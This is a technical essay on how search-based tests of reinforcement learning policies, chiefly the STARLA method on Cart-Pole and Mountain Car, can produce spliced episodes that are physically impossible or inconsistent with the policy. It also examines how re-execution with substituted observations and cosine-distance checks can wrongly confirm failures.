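# Valid, consistent and failing test episodes: when a generated scenario shows a real failure of a learned policy

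## What are valid, consistent and failing episodes?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for what it does and, over many attempts, shifts towards the actions that earn more. It learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Engineers test policies in simulation to find failures before a policy controls a real car or robot, and they often generate the tests with a search algorithm. The algorithm proposes step-by-step scenarios in which the policy is expected to fail, but some could never happen and others contain actions the policy would not take. Telling these apart from real failures needs a fairly exact vocabulary. Much of it comes from *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022), which presented a testing method called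 STARLA.

### A cart, a pole and a policy

Zolfagharian and colleagues tried STARLA on two problems, one of which is Cart-Pole, a standard toy problem. *Cart Pole*, from the software library Gymnasium, describes a cart that runs along a frictionless track with a pole hinged to its top. The task is to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The agent is the program that chooses the pushes, and everything else is the environment. A state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An action is a push of fixed force to the left or right. Each of the four numbers in the state starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. A run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart gets more than 2.4 units from the centre, or the run reaches its step limit. That limit is 500 steps in the current version and 200 in the older one. Zolfagharian and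 colleagues used a limit of 200.

The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for any state and action. In Cart-Pole only one next state is possible, and algorithmsbooks' *Cart-Pole* has the equations for it. The new position is the old position plus the old velocity times the length of a step. The push and gravity change the two velocities. A step lasts 0.02 seconds and a push has a force of 10 newtons, according to a docs.rs port of Gymnasium's version. So a cart at position 1.0 that moves right at 0.5 units per second will be at 1.01 one step later. This is true whichever way the agent pushes, because a push doesn't affect the position until the following step. A simulator is a program that computes such transitions one after another.

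An episode is a finite list of state–action pairs that begins in an initial state and finishes in an end state, where the agent can no longer act. Robotics texts such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) call a sequence of states and actions a trajectory. Running a policy in a simulator produces an episode, but because an episode is only a list, anyone could also write one by hand.

### Why testers search for failures

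The obvious way to test a policy is to run it from many random starts and count the failures. This works well if failures are common and runs are quick, but neither tends to be true of the systems people worry about. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that parks a car and found 132 failures in the 5,099 episodes of its training log, or 2.6%. It also reports that a single test of such systems can take tens of seconds of simulation. At thirty seconds a run, a 2.6% failure rate means about twenty minutes of simulation per failure, which is tolerable. But random sampling may need billions of runs when the failure probability is one in a billion, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024). One billion runs at thirty seconds each would take about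 950 years.

Testing outside the simulator doesn't solve this problem. It may be dangerous while a system is still in development, as Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*. Recorded logs of real systems also rarely contain the unsafe states that testers most want to see. Testers therefore use search to concentrate a limited number of runs where failure looks likely. STARLA further reduces the runs needed during the search by splicing pieces of recorded episodes into new ones, most of which it does not run until the search is over.

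Cart-Pole is a poor example of rare failures. Random testing of STARLA's Cart-Pole agent found an average of 1,789 failing episodes out of 5,441, about a third. Zolfagharian and colleagues attribute this to the standard reward, which does not discourage the cart from leaving the track, and they expect far fewer failures in real systems.

### Faults and failures, safety and reward

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) gives the usual definitions of a failure as a departure from correct service and a fault as its root cause. A tester observes the failure, such as the cart crossing the end of the track. The fault might be that the policy pushes right whenever the pole leans right, however close the cart is to the edge.

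Failures and faults do not match one to one. A single fault in a neural network can make many inputs fail, and *CAFD* (2026) warns that many failures may therefore come from only a few faults. A failure also need not indicate a bug, because no trained network is right every time. For that reason, *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) does not infer a bug from a wrong output alone.

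STARLA uses the word "fault" inconsistently. In the introduction, Zolfagharian and colleagues define a fault as a problem in the policy, but their Definition 4 applies the word to episodes, and their results count episodes. The average of 2,367 "faults" that the search found in Cart-Pole is therefore a count of failing episodes, and it doesn't show how many separate flaws in the policy caused them.

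They also separate functional faults from reward faults. An episode has a functional fault if any state in it breaks a stated requirement, regardless of the reward. It has a reward fault if its total reward is at or below a threshold. A driverless car that ignores a stop sign may arrive sooner and earn more, so an episode with a functional fault can still have a high reward. In Cart-Pole, the agent earns one point per step, and the only requirement is that the cart stay within 2.4 units of the centre. A fallen pole counts as a normal ending, on the grounds that running off the track can cause damage and a tilting pole does not. Oddly, this means that a run in which the cart leaves the track at step 190 has a functional fault, even though it earns around 190 points, well above the trained agent's average of 124. If the pole falls at step 30, the run earns only about 30 points but breaks no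 requirement.

STARLA searches only for functional faults and uses reward as one guide among others. Reward alone would be a weak guide to a good policy's failures because, as Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) observe in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a well-trained agent's reward generally stays high.

### The definitions, and the probability behind them

STARLA's Definition 2 defines valid and executable episodes. An episode is valid if each of its states is reachable from the initial state under the transition function. It is executable, or consistent with the policy, if an agent starting in the same initial state would select the episode's listed action in each state. Under Definitions 3 and 4, an episode fails if it contains a state in which a requirement does not hold. Zolfagharian's doctoral thesis, *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and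 Safety Monitoring* (2024), repeats these definitions unchanged.

To be useful for testing, validity has to mean that every listed state can follow directly from the state and action listed before it. The word "reachable" in the definition is too loose to ensure this. A cart can reach position 1.0 and position 2.3, so an episode that lists these positions one step apart would count as valid, even though no cart could move that far in one step.

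The probability of an episode makes the stricter reading exact. For an episode e with states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, …,

P(e) = p(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) × Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here p(s₀) is the probability of starting in s₀, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy picks action aₜ in state sₜ, and T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the environment then moves to state sₜ₊₁. The symbol Π means that the π and T factors are multiplied over all the steps. The end state has no π factor because the agent no longer acts there. This is the usual way to write the probability of a trajectory in reinforcement learning. Delecki and colleagues use a longer version, with extra factors for noisy sensors and outside disturbances.

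If any factor is zero, the product is zero, and which factor is zero shows what is wrong with the episode. If p(s₀) is zero, the episode starts in a state where no episode can start. If a T factor is zero, one of the steps is physically impossible. Either makes the episode invalid. If a π factor is zero, the policy would never take one of the listed actions, so the episode is inconsistent. The value of p(s₀) depends partly on the tester, because Gymnasium lets users widen the range of starting values. A start at position 1.5 is not allowed by default, but it is allowed once the range is widened to include it.

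Whether an episode fails depends only on its listed states, not on the product, so anyone can check for failure without a simulator or a policy. A failing episode is therefore easy to produce and, on its own, is weak evidence of a real failure. A policy's failure rate is the total probability of all failing episodes, so an episode with probability zero adds nothing to it, however severe the crash.

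### Eight kinds of episode

The three properties can vary separately, so there are eight combinations. In the examples, a hypothetical policy balances the pole well but lets the cart drift to the right, so the cart runs off the track from some starts but not others.

| Valid | Consistent | Failing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | From a permitted start, the policy follows the leaning pole to the right until the cart crosses 2.4. |
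| Yes | Yes | No | From another start, the same policy keeps the pole up for 200 steps and the cart stays on the track. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The listed pushes really would carry the cart past 2.4, but at step 30 the policy would have pushed the other way. |
| Yes | No | No | The listed pushes keep the cart near the centre for 200 steps, but the policy would have pushed differently at step 30. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Every push is the policy's own choice in the listed state, but the cart jumps from 1.0 to 2.3 in one step and then runs off the track. |
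| No | Yes | No | Every push is the policy's own choice, but the cart jumps from 2.3 back to 0 and finishes safely. |
| No | No | Yes | The cart jumps from 1.0 to 2.3, and a push that the policy would not make then sends it off the track. |
| No | No | No | The cart jumps from 2.3 back to 0, and pushes that the policy would not make keep it there. |

Only the case with three yeses is a failure of this policy in this environment.

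The episode with matching actions and an impossible jump is easy to mistake for a real failure. To get from 1.0 to 2.3 in 0.02 seconds, the cart would need a velocity of 65 units per second, but a single push changes its velocity by only about 0.2. A tester who checked only the actions would miss the jump. Splicing together real runs of the same policy can easily produce this defect, because the policy did choose every action and the jump occurs where the runs are joined.

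However, calling such an episode consistent fits awkwardly with Definition 2, which has the agent start from the same initial state. That suggests an actual run, and an actual run never reaches the state after an impossible jump. Such an episode can be consistent only if one presents each listed state to the policy separately and compares its choice with the listed action, which is how the π factors work. Zolfagharian and colleagues also blur the distinction in the STARLA paper's final check, where they label an episode "invalid" when the agent will not select the listed action, although under their own definition that is a failure of consistency.

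Failures that are valid but inconsistent turn up whenever testers rely on training logs, because an agent still in training explores at random and has not finished learning. Xu and colleagues re-ran 4,547 of the logged parking configurations with the final agent. Of these, 71 recorded failures now passed and 20 recorded passes now failed, lowering the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. The logged crashes had presumably all happened in the simulator, but many were not crashes of the policy under test.

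### When zero is not a clean line

A Cart-Pole state is four continuous numbers, so the probability of starting at any exact state is zero, even for ordinary starts. We therefore use probability density, which is probability per unit of volume, and call a start legitimate if its density is above zero. For Gymnasium's default start, the density is 10,000 (1/0.1⁴) inside the permitted box and zero outside it.

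The transitions are harder to check. The equations have no randomness, so only one next state is possible at each step, and a listed state that is wrong in the seventh decimal place is, strictly, impossible. To avoid rejecting episodes over rounding errors, validity in practice needs a tolerance, which requires the listed next state to lie within some small distance of the computed one. The size of that distance matters because an upright pole is unstable. Near the vertical, a small error in the angle grows roughly twentyfold over one second, even when the pushes are identical. An episode can therefore pass a tight tolerance at each step and still finish in a state that no real run from its start would reach.

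Randomness in the environment creates the opposite difficulty. If the simulator includes wind gusts that follow a bell curve, every next state has a probability density above zero, including the jump from 1.0 to 2.3, so nothing is formally invalid. The tester has to decide how improbable a step must be to count as impossible, because the definition doesn't set a threshold.

A policy can also be stochastic, giving each action a probability, and consistency then becomes a matter of degree. Requiring the product of the π factors to be large would rule out long episodes, even typical ones. If a policy gives its preferred push a probability of 0.9 in every state, the π factors for a 100-step episode that lists the preferred push every time multiply to about 1 in 38,000. It seems more sensible to set a minimum probability for each action, or to compare an episode with others of the same length.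 The question doesn't arise in STARLA, which assumes a deterministic policy with a finite set of actions, so that each π factor is either 0 or 1. Zolfagharian and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that random actions are unacceptable in many safety-critical settings.

### Solvability is a separate matter

An episode can be valid, consistent and failing even when the policy is not at fault. Suppose the tester widens the range of starts and the cart begins at 2.39, moving right at 3 units per second. One step later it is at 2.45, off the track, whichever way the agent pushes. A scenario is solvable if at least one sequence of available actions meets the requirement, so this one is unsolvable. The product above cannot show this, because P(e) covers only one sequence of actions, and solvability depends on all the sequences the agent could have followed from the same start.

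## How does a search come to propose episodes that nobody has run?

STARLA splices recorded runs into new episodes with a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the better ones, and repeats this for several generations. The candidates are episodes, and the search recombines their state–action pairs.

### The starting population and its scores

The starting population consists of ordinary runs. For Cart-Pole, Zolfagharian and colleagues ran the trained agent 1,500 times from random initial states and stored the results. They did the same for their other problem, Mountain Car. There, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth in a valley to reach the top of the right-hand hill, and it fails if it crosses the left-hand border. At this stage every episode is valid and consistent, because the simulator produced every state and the policy chose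 every action.

The search gives each episode three scores, and lower is better for all of them:

f₁(e) = the total reward of e

f₂(e) = 1 − the predicted probability that e contains a failing state

f₃(e) = the average, over the steps of e, of P(chosen action) − P(next most likely action)

The reward score is based on the assumption that unsafe behaviour tends to earn less reward. In Cart-Pole, each step earns one point, so the score only measures the length of an episode and favours short episodes whether or not the cart is near the edge of the track.

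The predicted probability comes from a random forest, a classifier that pools the votes of many decision trees. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained the Cart-Pole forest on the 1,500 runs plus 611 episodes from the agent's training. They sampled those training episodes in proportion to their position in the log, to favor later episodes, which are closer to what the finished policy does.

The certainty score favours episodes in which the agent nearly chose a different action, since a small change might make it do so. The score depends on the gap between the probabilities of the agent's top two actions. These probabilities presumably come from the values the agent uses to rank its actions, because a deterministic policy takes its top action with probability 1 and the gap would otherwise always be 1.

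STARLA can rank an episode that nobody has run because all three scores depend only on the written list of states and actions. For the same reason, no score gets worse when a step is physically impossible. The random forest is unlikely to detect such a step, because its input records which kinds of state occur in an episode but not their order. Zolfagharian and colleagues tried including the order, but dropped it because it improved the predictions only slightly.

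### Selection and the archive

The search chooses parents by tournament, drawing several episodes at random and favouring those with the best scores. After each generation, MOSA (Many-Objective Sorting Algorithm) selects the episodes that survive. It ranks the best episode on each score first and orders the rest by dominance, where one episode dominates another if it is no worse on any score and better on at least one. It also archives the episodes that reach a threshold on at least one score. For Cart-Pole, the thresholds were a reward of 70, a predicted failure probability of 95% and a certainty of 0.04. The search stops once it has reached all three thresholds, or after ten generations.

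An episode needs to meet only one threshold to be archived, so it may not contain a failing state. For example, a short Cart-Pole run in which only the pole falls qualifies on reward alone.

### Treating different states as the same

To join two runs, the search needs a point at which they are in roughly the same situation. Four continuous numbers almost never coincide exactly, so STARLA groups states into abstract states, and it does so by their Q-values. The Q-value Q*(s, a) is the highest total reward one can expect from state s onwards after taking action a there. The agents that Zolfagharian and colleagues tested learn estimates of these values and take the action with the highest one. Two states belong to the same abstract state if

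⌈Q*(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q*(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every available action a

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, so the formula sorts Q-values into buckets of width d. This is an approximate form of Q*-irrelevance abstraction, whose strict form groups states only if their Q-values are equal. Suppose d = 1 and one state has Q-values of 61.7 for pushing left and 61.2 for pushing right. The formula groups it with a state whose values are 61.9 and 61.4, because all four numbers round up to 62.

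Matching by bucket is transitive, so if one state matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. A rule that only required two Q-values to be within some distance of each other would not guarantee this. The drawback of buckets is that values as close as 61.99 and 62.01 land in different ones.

The width d determines how loose the matching is. The Cart-Pole data contained about 250,000 distinct states. At d = 0.005 there were 195,073 abstract states, which left few places to join episodes, and at d = 100 there were four. Zolfagharian and colleagues settled on d = 1 for Cart-Pole, with 1,035 abstract states, and d = 500 for Mountain Car, with 93. They chose the levels at which the random forest predicted failures well from few abstract states, and physical closeness wasn't part of the criterion. In Mountain Car, the predictions were equally accurate at d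 = 0.5, with 83,887 abstract states. The matching could therefore have been much tighter, although the search would then have found fewer joins.

The Mountain Car level is also puzzling. The agent loses one point per step for at most 200 steps, so accurate Q-values should lie roughly between −200 and 0, and a single bucket of width 500 would hold them all. Yet even buckets of width 10,000 left nine abstract states. With three actions, that is possible only if the estimates for at least one action span more than 10,000 points. An enormous penalty for crossing the left border could explain this, but it seems unlikely because the agent's average reward was −125 over runs averaging 112 steps. I think the agent's estimates were probably far from the true values, which makes them an unreliable basis for calling two states alike.

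Even perfect Q-values would not determine the physical situation, because a Cart-Pole state has four numbers and only two Q-values. A cart at the centre whose pole is certain to fall in 20 steps would share an abstract state with a cart near the edge that has an upright pole but is certain to leave the track in 20 steps, because both have 20 points still to come whichever way the agent pushes. Zolfagharian and colleagues accept that matched states may differ physically, but they report that positions, velocities and angles varied little within the abstract states they checked. This is some reassurance, but they checked the abstract states that appear in their rules for explaining failures, which may not be typical of the places where the search makes its joins.

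### A crossover, worked through

Crossover joins parts of different runs. The search picks a parent episode by tournament selection and a random cut point within it, looks for another episode that contains a state matching the one at the cut, and swaps the parts of the two episodes that come after the matching states.

Take two invented Cart-Pole runs. In the centre run, the cart stays near the middle for all 200 steps. In the edge run, it drifts to the right and leaves the track at step 169. The search cuts the centre run at step 80 and finds a match at step 150 of the edge run, with the Q-values from the example above. One of the new episodes consists of the first 79 pairs of the centre run followed by the last 20 of the edge run. Around the join, it lists these pairs:

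| Taken from | Position | Velocity | Pole angle (radians) | Angular velocity | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre run, step 79 | 0.300 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.10 | Right |
| Edge run, step 150 | 2.100 | 0.90 | 0.022 | −0.19 | Left |
| Edge run, step 151 | 2.118 | 0.70 | 0.018 | 0.11 | Right |

The policy chose each push in the state listed beside it, so every π factor in the episode's probability is 1. The step from 2.100 to 2.118 is also genuine. But a cart at 0.300 with a velocity of 0.20 can only be at 0.304 one step later, so the T factor at the join is 0 and the episode has probability zero. The impossible jump doesn't show in the pole's motion, because the pole's angle and angular velocity after the join are almost exactly what the equations predict from the step before.

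This episode looks promising from its scores because its reward, about 99, is lower than that of either run it came from, and it contains the states near the edge that the random forest associates with failure.

The swap also produces an episode that joins the opening of the edge run to the tail of the centre run. In this episode the cart makes an impossible jump from about 2.09 back to 0.304, then finishes safely. The episode is also 270 steps long, which is impossible unless the program trims it, because the environment stops at 200.

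A spliced episode copies its ending from an existing one. In Cart-Pole, crossing the 2.4 mark ends the run, so a spliced episode can contain a failure only if its ending comes from an episode that failed. Crossover therefore only proposes new ways to reach known failures, and nobody has simulated the step that joins the two parts. Spliced episodes also become parents in later generations, so one episode can contain several joins.

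The STARLA paper's pseudocode for this operation mistakenly builds one of the two new episodes from two openings. Zolfagharian's thesis corrects this to an opening and a tail. Both versions still cut the two runs at the same step number, whereas the equations beside them cut each run at its own matching state, as in the example. The equations must show the intended method, since cutting both runs at step 80 would generally join states that don't match.

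Zolfagharian and colleagues don't execute spliced episodes during the search because simulation takes a lot of computation. Instead, they check validity by re-executing episodes at the end. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, suggest that considering validity so late may hurt the method's performance. This seems right to me in principle, because the search can breed for generations from episodes that could never happen, but running every offspring to prevent this would take more computation.

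### Mutation

STARLA's other way of making episodes, mutation, does use the simulator. It picks one state in an episode, alters it slightly, and runs the agent to see what follows. For an agent that drives by camera, this might mean changing the brightness or adding a few black specks to represent dust on the lens. For Cart-Pole, it means changing the position, velocity or pole angle. STARLA rarely uses mutation because each one requires a run. On average, a Cart-Pole search ran 128 mutated episodes and left 5,313 flagged episodes to run afterwards.

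Zolfagharian and colleagues say that mutation helps to create valid and consistent episodes. That holds for everything after the altered state, since the simulator and the policy produce it together. The step into the altered state is more doubtful. If the cart should be at 0.304 and the mutation puts it at 0.320, Cart-Pole's equations do not allow that step. The defence is that such changes represent imprecise sensors or outside influences that the agent can't observe. But a sensor error changes only the agent's reading, while a gust of wind moves the cart, and we can't tell which happened from an episode that lists only one state per step.

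The search may also mutate an episode that crossover has just spliced. If the run then resumes from the altered state, any impossible join earlier in the episode remains. Restarting from the initial state would remove the join, but the agent might never reach the point where the mutation was meant to happen.

### Searches that change only the start

A search can avoid joins by changing only the initial state and letting the agent run. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) does this because changing states in the middle of an episode breaks the continuity required between successive states.

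They also tested how often interfering in the middle of a run causes collisions. They ran a driving agent 1,000 times, for 100 frames each, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. Forcing one frame per run caused no collisions. Forcing half the frames caused collisions in 11.5% of runs, but made the driving plainly unrealistic. MDPFuzz found 164 collisions by changing only the initial state. This is a count from a search, so it can't be compared directly with the 11.5% rate, but it shows that testers can find many collisions without interfering mid-run.

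MDPFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly mutates inputs in the hope of making a system fail. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, set out its procedure:

1. Sample initial states at random, run the agent from each, and put them in a pool.
2. Pick one from the pool, favouring those whose total reward changes most when the state changes slightly.
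3. Mutate it and run the agent from the result straight away.
4. Record the new initial state if the agent crashes. Otherwise, add it to the pool if it earned less reward than the original or led to an unfamiliar sequence of states.

The measure of unfamiliarity is the most elaborate part of the method, but it may not be worth including. When Mazouni and colleagues (2024) re-implemented MDPFuzz, a version without the measure found more failures than the full version in most cases.

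Every MDPFuzz episode is an actual run, so each later state follows from the one before it and the episode is consistent. Only the initial state can be invalid, so Pang and colleagues count a crash as a bug only if it comes from an initial state that is both valid and solvable.

In the original code for one test problem, Mazouni and colleagues (2024) found that the pool stored references to initial states instead of copies. The stored states therefore changed as the agent moved, and the pool filled up with final states, in which the agent had already failed or finished the task. Mutating these states and running the agent from them is likely to give very short runs. The simulator did execute those runs, but they started from states where an episode should have ended.

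The same idea extends from the agent's initial state to the whole environment. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) present Indago, a tool that searches over environment configurations. In their parking task, a configuration specifies the target space, the spaces that other cars occupy, and the position and heading of the agent's car. Indago trains a classifier on the configurations in which the agent succeeded or failed during training. It then searches for configurations that the classifier predicts are likely to make the agent fail, and runs the agent only in the most promising ones.

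Indago, like STARLA, ranks many candidates that nobody has run. But its candidates are only starting conditions, so they contain no later states or actions that could be wrong. Once the run begins, the simulator produces the states and the policy chooses the actions.

The starting conditions are also easy to check, because the developers write down rules for them. In the parking task, no car may occupy the target space, and the agent's car must start within 10 units of the centre in one direction and 5 in the other. If crossover combines a target at space 9 with parked cars at spaces 1, 3 and 9, Indago rejects the result without running it. Indago checks the result of each crossover and mutation, whereas STARLA checks validity only after the search. The rules are easy to overlook when writing conditions by hand. An example that Biagiola and Tonella use to explain crossover has a car at 7.5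 in the direction where the limit is 5.

Validity in this sense is partly a matter of choice. Indago's driving task requires at least three curves, one of them at least 120 degrees, so that the tracks are not trivial. A straight road is therefore invalid, although it is physically possible. In their review, Mazouni and colleagues complain that MDPFuzz's checks on mutated states are arbitrary too. I don't think a tester can avoid this entirely, since someone has to decide which starting conditions the test should cover. As a result, the same start can be valid in one tool and invalid in another.

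### Defects by type of generator

Some tools intervene while the agent is running. DeepCollision and MORLOT, which Mazouni and colleagues cover in their review, train a second agent to make the policy under test fail by changing its surroundings, such as traffic or weather. The policy still chooses its own actions, but the surroundings may change in ways that would not happen on a real road. The developers therefore add rules by hand, such as a limit on how quickly the weather can change. Other tests use a prepared sequence of actions to bring the agent close to danger before the policy takes over, so the opening may contain actions that the policy would not have chosen.

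The table compares these generators and the reuse of training logs. "Inconsistent" here means that the policy would choose a different action in a listed state.

| Generator | What produces the episode | Where it can be invalid | Where it can be inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splicing recorded runs (STARLA's crossover) | Pieces of existing episodes, with no new run | At a join, or by exceeding the step limit | Nowhere, if the pieces come from the finished policy |
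| Altering a state partway through (STARLA's mutation) | An existing opening, then a new run | At the altered state, or at an earlier join | Nowhere, if the opening comes from the finished policy |
| Altering the initial state (MDPFuzz) | A complete run | At the start | Nowhere |
| Altering the environment's configuration (Indago) | A complete run | In the configuration | Nowhere |
| Changing the surroundings during a run (DeepCollision, MORLOT) | A run with outside changes | At any of the changes | Nowhere |
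| Supplying the opening actions | A run that the agent takes over partway | At the start | In the opening |
| Reusing a training log | A run of an earlier version of the agent | Nowhere, if the environment is the same | Wherever the finished policy acts differently |

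## How is a proposed episode checked, and what does passing prove?

When a STARLA search ends, most of the episodes in its archive are only lists that have not been run in the simulator. Zolfagharian and colleagues run them and keep only those that are valid, consistent and failing, so a confirmed failure is any episode that passes this check.

### Re-executing an episode

Let s′ᵢ and a′ᵢ be the listed state and action at step i, and let sᵢ be the state that the simulator is actually in. The tester then proceeds as follows:

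1. Set the simulator to the listed initial state, s′₀.
2. At each step, give the policy the simulator's state, sᵢ, and note the action it chooses.
3. If it chooses the listed action, a′ᵢ, apply that action in the simulator and go on to the next step.
4. If it chooses anything else, give it the listed state, s′ᵢ, and note its new choice.
5. If the new choice is a′ᵢ, apply that action and go on. Otherwise, discard the episode.
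6. Keep the episode if the run reaches a failing state.

In observation substitution, the tester gives the policy the listed state instead of the actual one, without moving the simulated cart to that state. This is at least the natural reading of the paper, which describes replacing "the state observed by the agent". If the tester also moved the cart to each listed state, the simulator would reproduce every impossible jump in the episode, and an episode whose listed states show a failure would nearly always fail in the simulator too.

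Zolfagharian and colleagues don't test validity directly, although they call a discarded episode "invalid". The tester accepts or rejects an episode by comparing actions, and never requires the simulator's states to match the listed ones. After a bad join, the run continues from the cart's actual state. Every state in that run is physically possible, because the simulator computed it, but the run may be quite different from the episode that the search flagged.

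It is also unclear what happens if the list runs out with the cart still on the track and the pole still up. The tester could stop there or let the policy continue alone. Any later failure would then result from the policy's own actions, but the policy might never have reached that point without help.

### The case for substitution

To defend substitution, Zolfagharian and colleagues assume that the environment is random, note that the listed states are real simulator states, and report that the listed and actual states were usually similar. They add that real sensors are imperfect, so a policy may well receive a slightly wrong reading.

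Randomness can stop a genuine episode from repeating exactly, but Cart-Pole's equations contain none, and Zolfagharian and colleagues do not describe adding any. Even random transitions would not justify a false observation. If a gust of wind could have carried the cart to the listed position, the tester should reproduce the gust and let the policy respond to the cart's actual position.

Each listed state occurred in some run, but this doesn't mean that it could occur at this point in this run. In the spliced episode from the previous section, a cart was at position 2.100 at one time, but it could not have been there 0.02 seconds after it was at 0.300.

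The argument that sensors are imperfect is more persuasive, because engineers should want to know if a small sensor error makes a policy drive off the track. However, the tester then needs to say how large the sensor's errors could be. The longer trajectory formula that Delecki and colleagues use can account for this because it includes the probability of each sensor reading given the true state. Suppose the position sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. The reading will be off by 0.1 units or more about one time in twenty, so a substitution of that size is plausible. An error of 1.8 units, as at the join in the spliced episode, is 36 standard deviations out and will almost certainly never happen.

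Ordinary sensor errors also have no particular direction, whereas substitution supplies a wrong reading exactly when the policy would depart from the list, and that reading brings the policy back to it. This resembles an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a policy's inputs to make it act badly. Zolfagharian and colleagues distinguish STARLA from such attacks because these attacks lead to unrealistic states and test robustness, not whether the policy meets its requirements. It is therefore odd that the final check relies on something so similar.

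### What a cosine distance of 0.25 allows

The evidence that substitutions are small consists of two figures. Wherever the policy departed from the list, Zolfagharian and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the simulator's state and the listed state. It was below 0.25 for 94% of these deviations in Cart-Pole and 99% in Mountain Car. The cosine distance between two states s and s′ is

d(s, s′) = 1 − (s · s′) / (|s| |s′|)

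Here s · s′ is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two states, and |s| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in s. If we picture the two states as arrows, the distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

A distance of 0.25 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, which is fairly wide. The measure also ignores the lengths of the arrows, so doubling every number in a state produces a state at distance 0. As a result, it can be a poor guide to physical closeness:

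| Problem | Simulator's state | Listed state | Gap in position | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | (−0.5, 0.05) | (−1.1, −0.05) | 0.6 | 0.01 |
| Mountain Car | (0.05, 0.03) | (−0.05, 0.03) | 0.1 | 1.47 |
| Cart-Pole | (0.304, 0.395, 0.022, −0.186) | (2.100, 0.90, 0.022, −0.19) | 1.8 | 0.16 |

A Mountain Car state consists of a position and a velocity. At (−0.5, 0.05), the car is near the bottom of the valley and moving right, away from danger. At (−1.1, −0.05), it is moving left and, under the standard equations, will cross the left border at −1.2 on the third step whatever the agent does. The cosine distance between these two states is almost zero. Yet the distance between two cars with the same velocity and positions only 0.1 units apart is far above the 0.25 threshold if they are on opposite sides of position zero.

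The standard Mountain Car makes a high percentage almost inevitable. The car's speed never exceeds 0.07, while its position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6, so position dominates the calculation. Any two states to the left of −0.19 are within 0.25 of each other, whatever their velocities. That region contains both the bottom of the valley, where runs begin, and the left border, where failures occur. Any random pair of states from this region would pass.

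The Cart-Pole row is the join from the spliced episode. Cart-Pole's equations give the simulator's state after the last step of the opening. The listed position is wrong by 1.8 units on a track 4.8 units wide, but the distance is only 0.16. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest that deviating states are similar because the search joins episodes at matching abstract states. But those matches depend on Q-values, which do not determine the cart's position.

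These calculations use the raw numbers. Zolfagharian and colleagues do not mention rescaling the states before measuring the distance, and the choice of scale greatly affects the result. Rescaling both Mountain Car variables to run from 0 to 1 reduces the distance between the first pair in the table from 0.01 to 0.0015, while rescaling them to run from −1 to 1 raises it to 1.37. Reporting the typical error in each variable in its own units, alongside the same figure for randomly paired states, would be more informative.

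### Why the discard rule rarely applies

The rule for discarding episodes does not guard against excessive substitution. It requires the policy to choose the listed action when it receives the listed state, but every state–action pair in the list comes from a run of the finished policy. STARLA assumes that this policy is deterministic, so the policy must choose the same action when it receives that state again.

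The rule should discard an episode only in unusual cases. This follows from Zolfagharian and colleagues' description of the method, although they do not say it themselves. For example, rounding a stored state might make a policy switch between two actions it had rated almost equally, or a policy with a memory might respond to earlier inputs as well as the current one.

If the rule almost never applies, every listed action is the action taken, so the check replays the listed actions from the listed start. For a deterministic policy without memory, the tester could leave out the policy, feed the listed actions to the simulator and get the same result.

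The replay still filters out many episodes. In the spliced episode, the simulator reproduces the centre run for the first 79 steps, and the policy makes every listed push without help. After that, the cart's listed position is 2.100 and its listed velocity is 0.90, but the simulated cart is at 0.304 with a velocity of 0.395.

From here, the tester replays the pushes that once carried a cart from 2.100 to the edge. Cart-Pole has no friction, so a push changes the cart's velocity by the same amount wherever the cart is, provided the pole's motion is the same. The simulated cart therefore moves like the original, but about 0.5 units per second slower. After 0.38 seconds, it reaches only about 0.41. The tester rejects the episode because no failure occurs, even though every push matched the policy's choice.

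A closer match can produce the opposite result. Suppose a different opening brings the cart to 2.15, with its velocity and the pole's motion exactly as listed. The replayed pushes will now carry the cart past 2.4. Suppose also that the policy, given the true position, would push left five times in a row, which would stop the cart at about 2.20. The pole would probably fall soon afterwards, but that does not break STARLA's requirement. Whenever the listed action is a push to the right, the tester gives the policy the listed state, in which the cart is 0.05 units further from the edge, and the policy pushes right. The cart leaves the track, so the tester confirms a failure that the policy would have avoided with accurate readings.

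### When no substitution is needed

A pass proves that the policy fails by itself from the listed start if the run needs no substitutions. If the run needs even one, a pass proves only that the policy fails under some set of altered observations. The tester can then find out whether the policy would also have failed without them by running it again with no substitutions.

In a deterministic simulator, a deterministic policy has only one unaided run from each starting state. Crossover normally takes a spliced episode's starting state from an existing episode, so re-executing the spliced episode without substitutions just repeats the policy's one run from that state. For Cart-Pole, the starting population will usually contain that run already, so splicing can add new failures only through altered observations.

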